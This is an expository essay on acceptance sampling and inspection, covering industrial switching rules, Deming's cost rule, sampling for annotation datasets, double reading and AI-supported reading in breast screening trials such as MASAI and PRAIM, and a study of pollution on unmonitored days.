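In 1943, Dodge proposed continuous sampling for production lines without natural batches. The inspector checks every part until, say, 100 in a row are good. She then checks one in ten at random, and goes back to checking every part as soon as she finds a defective one. In the long run, she examines about 11% of all parts if the defect rate is steady at 0.1%, about 23% if it is 1%, and about 95% if it is 5%. The plan thus increases inspection when quality is worse, without anyone having to estimate the quality first.

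### How past batches affect the next inspection

The military standard did something similar with batches. Each supplier began on normal inspection, and the inspector then followed switching rules, which Brown and Rutemiller, in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, set out for the 1963 version:

- If two of any five consecutive batches fail, inspection becomes tightened. The sample usually stays the same size, but the inspector tolerates fewer defects.
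- After five consecutive batches pass, inspection returns to normal.
- If ten consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection, sampling stops.
- After ten consecutive batches pass with very few defects in total, the inspector may use a much smaller sample. This reduced inspection ends as soon as a sample has too many defects.

In the 80-part plan, tightened inspection lowers *c* from 2 to 1. A supplier whose parts are 2% defective, twice the AQL, gets 78% of his batches through normal inspection. But in any five batches, he has a 29% chance of at least two failures, compared with 2% for a supplier at exactly 1%, so he will soon be on tightened inspection. Only 52% of his batches pass there, and his chance of getting five in a row through is 4%. Unless his parts improve, he will probably reach the limit of ten and lose the right to sampling.

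Brown and Rutemiller calculated the long-run share of batches that pass under all these rules together, treating the ten batches after a stop as rejected. The middle column below gives the chance of passing under the normal plan alone, with an AQL of 0.4%, where a batch passes if at most one of 125 sampled parts is defective.

| Defective parts in the supplier's output | Batches that pass without switching | Batches that pass with switching |
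|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.24% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| 0.40% | 91.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.80% | 73.6% | 43.0% |
| 1.20% | 55.7% | 23.3% |

The switching rules hardly affect good suppliers, but for a supplier whose defect rate is twice the AQL, they raise the share of batches that fail from about a quarter to more than half. No single sample of 125 parts could distinguish so sharply between defect rates of 0.4% and 0.8%. The rules do so by using evidence from many batches. They require little extra work overall, because good suppliers get reduced inspection.

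The rules also give suppliers a financial reason to improve how they make the parts. Suppliers pay for sorting or taking back rejected batches, and their costs fall again only after a run of good ones. Dodge wrote in 1942 that varying the severity of inspection with producers' records was meant to encourage them to control their own processes. ISO now says the purpose is to use the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" on the producer. NIST reports that Ed Schilling, another specialist, compared a single plan to "a lone sniper" and a scheme of linked plans to a fusillade.

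Critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, found the rules too harsh on suppliers near the AQL. In the table, a supplier at exactly 0.4% has 14% of his batches rejected, although the buyer has called that rate acceptable. The Japanese Standards Association adopted more complicated rules, while Brown and Rutemiller proposed simpler ones. Their rules raise acceptance at the AQL from 85.9% to 87.0% for this plan and from 94.7% to 96.8% for the next larger sample. Under any of these rules, the pressure on suppliers depends on repeated dealings, because someone who sells only one batch faces only the single sample.

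### Deming's case for inspecting all or nothing

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese industry after the war, thought that buyers of ordinary parts should mostly avoid acceptance sampling. In his book *Out of the Crisis* he compared *k*₁, the cost of inspecting one part, with *k*₂, the cost of letting a defective part into production, where someone may have to take a finished machine apart to replace it. If a fraction *p* of the parts are defective, inspecting one avoids an expected loss of *p* × *k*₂. The buyer should therefore inspect every part if *p* is above *k*₁/*k*₂ and none if it is below. If inspection costs $1 and a missed defect costs $50, the threshold is 2%.

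This rule doesn't use sampling because Deming assumed a stable process, in which each part has the same chance of being defective regardless of the others. Suppose that chance is 3%, and an inspector draws 80 parts from each of two batches of 1,000. She finds no defective parts in the first sample and five in the second, so she accepts the first batch and rejects the second. But the remaining 920 parts in each batch are 3% defective on average, because the samples differed only by luck.

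That argument fails when batches really differ, for instance because a tool broke. The table compares the average cost of the three policies for a batch of 1,000 parts, using Deming's costs of $1 and $50. Under the sampling plan, inspectors check 80 parts, accept the batch if they find two or fewer defects, and sort the whole batch otherwise.

| Defective parts | No inspection | Inspect everything | 80-part sampling plan |
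|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every batch | $500 | $1,000 | $561 |
| 5% in every batch | $2,500 | $1,000 | $1,318 |
| 0.5% in nine batches out of ten, 10% in the tenth | $725 | $1,000 | $388 |

Sampling is never the cheapest policy when the process is stable, but it is by far the cheapest when there is an occasional bad batch, because the sample nearly always identifies that batch. The average defect rate in the last row is 1.45%, so a buyer who applied Deming's rule to the average alone would inspect nothing and pay almost twice as much as one who sampled.

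SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), an article by a software vendor, therefore lists four assumptions that the rule depends on. In practice, a buyer can rely on the rule only if somebody is monitoring the process and keeps out parts made while something was wrong with it. She also has to know *p*, usually from past samples, and a new supplier gives her no such record. A supplier who mixes the output of a good machine and a bad one may give her a misleading average, and ISO tells users to apply its plans separately to each producer and process.

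A buyer also can't inspect every part if the test destroys it. Standard sampling plans protect her less in this case than they seem to. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) points out that these plans limit the risk for the batch as it was before the test, but the buyer receives only what is left. A batch of 100 fuses with four bad ones meets a limit of fewer than 5% bad. If the inspector burns out 20 good fuses, the four bad ones make up 5% of the remaining 80, which no longer meet the limit.

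### Controlling the process

Deming's rule tells a buyer how to live with a given defect rate, but both he and Dodge wanted producers to lower it. Their main instrument was the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. A worker takes samples at regular intervals and plots the share of defective parts. If a process normally produces 2% and each sample has 200 parts, chance alone will rarely take the share more than three standard deviations above 2%, or

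0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98/200) = 5.0%.

Ten defective parts in a sample are therefore a reason to stop and look for a cause, such as a worn tool. A sampling plan would also have rejected that batch, but the chart prompts people to check the machine, which can prevent the next bad batch.

The American military came to accept this view. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996) encourages contractors to offer process controls in place of prescribed sampling, and describes this as a change from detection to prevention. According to Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*, the department wanted defect rates of 1 to 100 per million, and people took this to mean that the department could tolerate no defects in a sample. The standard's sampling plans therefore have *c* = 0, and it treats them as an interim measure until the contractor's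 process control is good enough. ASTM republished the plans in a 2024 guide for industries that still use them.

A zero-acceptance plan, which rejects a batch if the sample contains any defects, needs fewer parts for the same consumer's risk. With a sample of 35, the buyer has the same 10% risk of accepting a batch that is 6.5% defective as under the 80-part plan. But the zero-acceptance plan rejects about 30% of batches that are 1% defective, compared with 5% under the 80-part plan, so it shifts much of the burden to the supplier. That may be reasonable if a 1% defect rate really is unacceptable.

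The 35-part test can't show that a supplier meets a target of 100 defects per million, however. A batch with ten times that defect rate would pass 97% of the time. The inspector would need to check about 30,000 parts for a 95% chance of seeing one defect at the target rate, according to the formula for finding at least one fault. At such low rates, the buyer learns more from the supplier's process records than from any sample she could afford.

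### When inspectors miss defects

All these curves assume that the inspector recognises every defective part she examines. See and colleagues report that inspectors typically miss 20% to 30% of defects. If an inspector misses a quarter of them, a batch with 5% defective looks to her like one with 3.75%, and its chance of passing the 80-part plan rises from 23% to 42%.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the inspector also rejects one good part in a hundred, a batch with 1% defective passes only 84% of the time instead of 95%, and some batches with no defects fail. The 2026 ISO standard has a clause on inspection errors, and a buyer who knows the error rates can choose *n* and *c* to allow for them. Usually the buyer would have to measure those rates first, for example by slipping parts with known defects into the inspector's tray. The problem is harder for people who look for very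 rare targets, such as readers of breast scans.

Missed defects also weaken the case for full inspection. If inspectors catch only three quarters of the defects, checking a part saves only 0.75 × *p* × *k*₂ on average, and Deming's dividing line in the example rises from 2% to 2.7%. Above that line, a buyer who inspects every part still lets a quarter of the defects into production.

### Sampling plans for labelled data

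People who build machine learning datasets pay annotators to label thousands of texts or images and, like a parts buyer, need to know whether a delivery is good enough. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, found that projects usually check a small number of labels chosen without statistical justification. With 100 checked labels and a true error rate of 5%, the estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

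They proposed acceptance sampling instead and tested it on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences with marked names, 6.4% of 3,380 sentences contained an error. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 2.0% of 24,799 reviews had the wrong label. The strict plans treat an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, while the relaxed plans use 2% and 5% and allow larger risks of a wrong decision. The table gives the number of labels an expert had to check, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

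| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sample, stopping early | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential, no maximum | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, with a maximum | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Estimating the error rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |

The bottom row shows the sample size needed for a reasonably narrow estimate of the error rate, assuming the labels are acceptable. For CoNLL, whose error rate is far above both limits, the sequential test needed less than a sixth of the single sample under the strict plan and rejected the data almost every time. The IMDB error rate lies between the strict limits, and the runs did not consistently accept or reject the data. With no maximum sample size, the sequential test took twice as many labels as a single sample under the relaxed plan. The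 saving in Klie and colleagues' simulations therefore depends on the labels being clearly good or clearly bad, which nobody knows beforehand. The test also assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold in a live project, for example if one careless annotator made most of them.

*SEATauBench* (2026) used a sampling plan to check a language model's translations of a test of customer service agents. The model translated the test into Indonesian, Thai, Filipino, Vietnamese and Chinese, producing about 1,290 pieces of text per language. Native speakers reviewed between 167 and 254 pieces in each language. For each language, the developers chose the largest *c* that would give a translation with at least 5% major errors no more than a 5% chance of passing. The resulting limits ranged from three to seven major errors. The reviewers' final count was two for Indonesian, one each for Vietnamese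 and Chinese, and none for Thai or Filipino, so all five translations passed.

The guarantee requires a random sample, but only 90 or 91 of the texts in each language had to be drawn at random. The developers added many of the others to cover more kinds of material. The same formula applied to the random part alone would allow one major error, and no language had more than one there, so the verdicts would be the same. It is more awkward that the developers reclassified five Indonesian findings that reviewers had first called major. They had a good reason in four cases, where the translated term was intentional and the software converted it back. But with all five counted, Indonesian would have had seven major errors against a limit of seven. Inspectors should decide what counts as a defect before they see the sample.

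Translations that passed the review could also still have common faults. An automatic check of all 14,890 product names in customers' orders against the catalogue found that 2,849 (19%) didn't match. A reviewer who reads one text at a time can't see that another text uses a different name for the same product. The developers corrected these mismatches in a later release.

Sometimes finding the cause of the errors is more useful than deciding whether to accept the batch. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models on machine-written programming problems, checked 150 randomly chosen problems by hand and found that 12.7% had a wrong solution. The expected test results were wrong just as often, and 94% of those errors came from problems that didn't properly describe their input and output. The project added a filter that removes such problems before training, much as a factory would replace a worn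 tool.

### An independent sample for model-written programs

Acceptance sampling works only if the supplier hasn't adjusted the batch to fit the sample. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) measured what happens when this condition isn't met. Language models wrote programs to predict how a simulated environment behaves, and revised them against a sample of that behaviour. Of 650 programs that ended with a perfect score on their own sample, 40 failed on a fresh sample of the same size.

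A fresh sample didn't catch every faulty program either. Sixty programs lacked a rule for a rare kind of behaviour because it had never occurred in the examples used to write them. The behaviour appeared in the fresh sample for 35 of them, which all failed, but not for the other 25, which all passed. A fresh sample removes the advantage of having seen the test, but an inspector still needs a large one to be fairly sure of catching a rare fault.

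## Two readers for one scan: double reading in breast screening

A larger sample doesn't help an inspector who looks at a defect and misses it. Breast screening programmes examine every scan, so they have no sampling error, but their readers still miss cancers. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has breast cancer, and the cancer may appear on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as a faint shadow a few millimetres wide. European programmes therefore usually have two people read each mammogram, and a third person or a meeting settles disagreements. In the United States one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

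### From the mammogram to the recall

In Germany, two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, such as ultrasound, and doctors may take a tissue sample (a biopsy). Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through these steps in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their scans discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. In Britain, a third reader or a panel decides disputed cases, a step known as arbitration.

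Programmes differ on whether the second reader may know the first reader's decision. The second reading is independent only if she doesn't know it, but British software lets her look it up. European guidance used to recommend blinding the second reader to the first decision, but *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that the latest version does so only for research studies. In the studies that *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias* reviews, blinded readers recalled more women and detected more cancers than readers who could see the first decision.

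### How much a second reader can add

Suppose each reader finds 80% of cancers and misses a share *q* = 20%. If their misses are independent, both readers miss *q*² = 4% of cancers. More generally, let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one reader's miss says nothing about the other's and 1 if they always miss the same cancers. The share that both miss is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

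With *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both readers miss a cancer is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. The second reader then raises detection from 80% to 88% instead of 96%, so the correlation halves the gain from adding her.

Two readers who never speak to each other can still miss many of the same cancers, because they look at the same scans. Suppose a third of cancers are faint, and each reader independently misses 60% of the faint ones and none of the others. Each reader misses 20% of all cancers. Both miss 36% of the faint ones, or 12% of all cancers, compared with 4% if their misses were unrelated. Blinding keeps the second reader from copying the first one's mistakes, but it doesn't make a faint tumour easier to see. AI models that judge the same text can share errors in a similar way.

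*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) covers a year of records on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. Of the 7,055 cancers that screening detected, the second reader alone spotted 627, or 8.9%. The example in which each reader finds 80% of cancers and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 predicts 9.1%. But the share would also be 9.1% if each reader found 90% of cancers and their misses were independent. The English figure therefore can't show whether readers are very good or tend to miss the same cancers. That requires knowing how many cancers both readers missed.

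### Settling disagreements

A second reader also raises false alarms, so the programme needs a rule for cases where the two readers disagree. In the invented example below, 100 women have cancer and 10,000 don't. The readers find cancers as above, with a correlation of 0.5. Each flags 400 healthy women, including 250 whom both flag. They therefore disagree about 16 women with cancer and 300 without. An arbiter reviews these 316 cases and recalls 12 of the women with cancer and 60 of the others.

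| Rule | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 80 | 400 |
| Recall if either reader is suspicious | 88 | 550 |
| Recall only if both are suspicious | 72 | 250 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 84 | 310 |

Arbitration finds more cancers than a single reader and recalls fewer healthy women, but it requires twice as many readings plus 316 arbitrations. Compared with recalling every disputed case, it misses four more cancers but spares 240 healthy women the tests. Whether one earlier diagnosis is worth 60 false alarms is a value judgement that depends on how much harm each false alarm does.

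The English records follow the same pattern. First readers wanted to recall 4.8% of women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.2%. After arbitration the programme recalled 4.1%, fewer than the first readers alone would have, and double reading also detected more cancers. The comparison somewhat favours double reading, though. If a first reader flagged a woman and the arbiter decided not to recall her, she had no further tests, and the records don't count any cancer she had as detected.

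Some of those women probably did have cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations in a population based screening program* cites two studies in which women cleared by a consensus meeting were more likely to develop cancer before the next screening than women cleared by both readers. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, describe two years of disputed cases at one unit in Northern Ireland. The unit's meetings discussed 815 women and recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer.

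Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a Dutch region where neither reader saw the other's result, the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 scans and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. That is about seven or eight extra recalls for each extra cancer. Two studies by Posso and co-authors, which the Dutch paper discusses, found no clear gain in detection, but they had smaller samples and a different kind of programme, with arbitration. Such differences are a reason to ask exactly how a programme uses its second reader. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) sorts the evidence by the version of double reading each study examined.

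### Tired readers and rare cancers

Readers work through mammograms in batches of a few dozen. If attention fades towards the end of a batch and both readers use the same order, they will be least alert for the same women and more likely to miss the same cancers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy on almost 1.2 million women in England. In half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order from the first.

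The change made no significant difference. Screening detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. There was little decline to correct, because readers didn't get worse as they went through a batch. They recalled fewer women while their detection rate stayed the same, according to NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that the improvement continued for up to 60 cases, so the researchers suggested that batches of up to that size would probably help.

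The rarity of cancer may be a greater problem than fatigue. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in artificial baggage scans (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

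Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar difference among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

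A reader who rarely sees a cancer may search for less time or want stronger evidence before she flags one. That can be sensible when nearly every woman is healthy, because it limits false alarms. But it affects both readers, so a second reading doesn't remove the problem. A programme could sort the scans by risk, so readers expect more cancers in one pile than in another.

### An early trial of one reader with a computer

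Double reading takes a lot of specialist time, and programmes have long hoped that software could replace one of the readers. CADET II, a British trial that ran in 2006 and 2007, tested computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots for the reader to check. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* explains that the trial randomly assigned women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Researchers could therefore compare the two methods on the same mammograms for nearly all the women.

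The two methods found almost the same number of cancers. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading in mammography screening?*, a systematic review, gives these results for 28,204 women:

| Measure | Double reading | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.06 | 7.02 |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 87.7% | 87.2% |
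| Share of healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 97.4% | 96.9% |

One reader with CAD recalled five more women per 1,000 than two readers did, which used up some of the time the software saved. All the readers had at least six years' experience, so the result may not hold for beginners. The sensitivity figures are also uncertain because follow-up was incomplete, and a cancer that both methods missed counts only if somebody finds it later.

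### Sending most scans to one reader: the MASAI trial

Newer software learns from large collections of past mammograms. The Swedish MASAI trial used such software to decide how many people should read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results.

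In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The readers could see the score from the start. For scans with scores of 8 or more, they could also display marks on suspicious areas, but only at the end of their own reading. The riskiest 1% or so of scans carried a flag, and readers were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

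| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the gain in detection was smaller in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, at 6.1 cancers per 1,000 against 5.1 in the control group, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because the radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps came to trust it more.

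The trial can't show which part of the method helped, because the radiologists had marks to guide them and also knew that cancer was more common among high-scoring scans. Hernström and colleagues intended this knowledge to create a "beneficial bias". They hoped it would make radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and less likely to overlook cancers in women with high ones. This deliberately uses the prevalence effect, and it will do harm if the software gives a low score to a scan with cancer.

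### Why the cancers that appear later matter most

A count of detected cancers leaves out the ones that readers missed. It can also go up because readers find more tumours that would never have harmed anyone. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, often because the woman noticed a symptom. Interval cancers therefore provide information about women the programme sent home, much as random audits do about tax returns with low risk scores.

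Interval cancers don't measure readers' mistakes exactly. Some grow so fast that nothing was visible at the screening. Reviewers who know where a cancer later appeared can see signs of it on the earlier mammogram in 20% to 25% of cases, according to the paper on discordant interpretations. Readers may also miss a slow-growing cancer that causes no symptoms before the next screening, so it never counts as an interval cancer. But if a trial assigns women at random, fast-growing cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in interval cancers would suggest an effect of the reading method.

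Interval cancers are also rare, which is why MASAI needed about 100,000 women. Before the trial, its researchers decided to treat AI-supported reading as no worse than double reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

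AI-supported reading therefore narrowly passed the test, but the trial didn't establish that it prevents interval cancers. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in these cancers to an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the outcome as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates the result. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the types with a poorer outlook (43 against 59), but the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive, not as formal tests.

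Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% in the other group. The researchers calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by all those found at screening or in the interval. That gives 338 out of about 420 for the AI group and 262 out of about 355 for the other group. Most of the increase comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding many harmless tumours would also raise sensitivity measured this way.

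The two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers, so the 65 extra known cases in the AI group need an explanation. Chance may account for some. Others may be slow-growing cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, and some may never have caused harm. If AI-supported reading mainly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next screening round than the double-reading group.

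Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow the women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from British services, with 39 months of follow-up. The first readers had found 43.7% of the cancers and the software found 54.1%, including a quarter of the interval cancers. Long follow-up adds many cancers that were small or absent at the time of the scan, so these figures don't mean that British readers are half as good as those in CADET II. The team also ran the software at 12 sites without using its results for patients, and had to reset the threshold for flagging a scan because the new scans differed from the old ones.

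### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger than MASAI but did not assign scans at random. Its 119 radiologists, at 12 sites, could choose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI support. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used that viewer. The software tagged about 57% of scans as normal. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans normal, the viewer showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

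After adjustment, AI-supported reading detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 detected without it. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI support, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked some useful functions. This left more cancers among the scans read without AI, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to scans that radiologists were about as likely to read with AI as without it. Before this adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the group without AI. The adjustment enlarged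 the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one.

Eisemann and colleagues checked the method in several ways, including by analysing a made-up treatment that should have had no effect. They found almost none. That makes a large hidden bias less likely, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed the correction. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. The study had not yet measured interval cancers.

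Other trials have used AI in different roles. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, replacing one of two radiologists with software increased the number of cancers detected by 4%. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8% in the AI-STREAM study. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these two studies with MASAI and reports an average gain of 13%, with a range from a 17% loss to a 55% gain. It advises against using this average because the trials addressed different questions.

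### When readers follow the software too closely

Automation bias is the tendency to accept software's suggestions without enough thought. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists thought was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

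Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience protected them only partly. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a real clinic, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient depended on the answers. This comparison also doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same scans without a suggestion.

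Designers can reduce the bias by showing the software's assessment only after the reader has formed her own opinion. PRAIM's safety net and MASAI's marks worked this way, and radiologists often disagreed with the software. In PRAIM they rejected more than half of the safety net's warnings. In MASAI they recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged as extra-high-risk, despite the instruction to recall most of them.

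This is good evidence that radiologists can resist false alarms, but they may find it harder to resist the AI when it wrongly tags a scan as normal. In PRAIM they could see the normal tag before they opened a scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may exploit automation bias, which could help by preventing unnecessary recalls. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the tagged scans in the AI group. The number they missed will become clearer when the interval cancers are known.

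MASAI is the best available evidence against this worry. Most scans in its AI group had only one reader, who had seen a reassuring score, yet interval cancers did not measurably increase. That result includes any harm from automation bias. But the trial used one AI system and one make of scanner, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience.

A trial also can't show how many years of using the software would affect radiologists. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a related question at four Polish centres. Doctors who examined the bowel without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients and the workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill.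 But if screening radiologists come to depend on the software, they will be less able to notice its mistakes.

### Finding cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused the woman problems in her lifetime. She then goes through unnecessary treatment, and nobody can tell that it was unnecessary. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some cases of DCIS ever become invasive.

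Extra readers, whether people or programs, tend to find more DCIS. In the English records, DCIS made up 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader spotted, compared with 22.0% of the rest. In PRAIM, AI support raised the detection rate of DCIS from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. More than half of the apparent gain in detection therefore came from DCIS.

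MASAI's results are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in low-grade DCIS. Many of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Earlier treatment may have helped these women, but small size alone doesn't show that a cancer was dangerous. Supporters of AI can also argue that finding DCIS early prevents some invasive cancers later. Researchers will have to test that by checking whether invasive cancers become less common in later screening rounds.

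### Britain's three-way trial

The British trial EDITH compares two ways of using AI with ordinary double reading. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), its entry in a trial register, gives the plan for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day falls at random into one of three groups:

- Two human experts read every scan.
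- One expert reads every scan, and AI takes the place of the second reader.
- AI scores the scans first. One expert reads those with a low score and two read those with a high score, and all of them can see the AI's result.

In every group, people arbitrate disagreements. When the AI gives a very high score, the scan goes to arbitration even if the readers see nothing wrong. The researchers consider finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women worthwhile and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random from the approved ones, so the trial, unlike MASAI, won't depend on a single product. The team had tested four systems beforehand, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial*.

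The register gave 1 May 2026 as the planned start. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that the first women joined at Cambridge on 23 November, and NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says other sites will open in the following months. The health service has a strong reason to hope for fewer readings. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that more than a fifth of the service's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, though he warned the trial would be no quick fix.

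EDITH's main analysis will compare detected cancers and recalls. Data on interval cancers will follow once the women have had another screening or more than three years have passed. Britain screens women every three years, while most of MASAI's participants in Sweden came back after a year and a half to two years. A cancer that a British reader misses therefore has longer to grow before the next screening, so MASAI's result on interval cancers may not hold in Britain.

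## How the inspected adapt to a known rule: air monitors, size thresholds and hired auditors

Unlike the tumours that radiologists look for, firms and city governments can learn an inspector's rule and adjust to it. They can behave well on the day of the check, change the figures they report or hire a lenient auditor. The official records then look better than the truth, so researchers need other evidence to detect the adjustment.

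### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air, and more than 1,200 monitoring sites measure whether counties comply. Most sites use filters that staff collect and take to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run one day in six. About 600 sites run one day in six. At the end of each year, the EPA publishes the next year's monitoring days on its website.

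When a county breaks air pollution limits, its factories face more inspections and larger fines, new plants must install the cleanest technology whatever it costs, and the EPA can block most highway projects. Local officials and factory owners therefore both want clean air on monitoring days.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to find out what happened on the other days. It passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres. Zou took the squares around 1,193 sites with the one-in-six schedule, from 2001 to 2013, and fitted

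log(particles) = *a* + *β* × (1 if the monitor is off that day, 0 if it is on).

Here *β* is roughly the percentage by which pollution is higher on unmonitored days. It was 1.6%, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth, monitored day.

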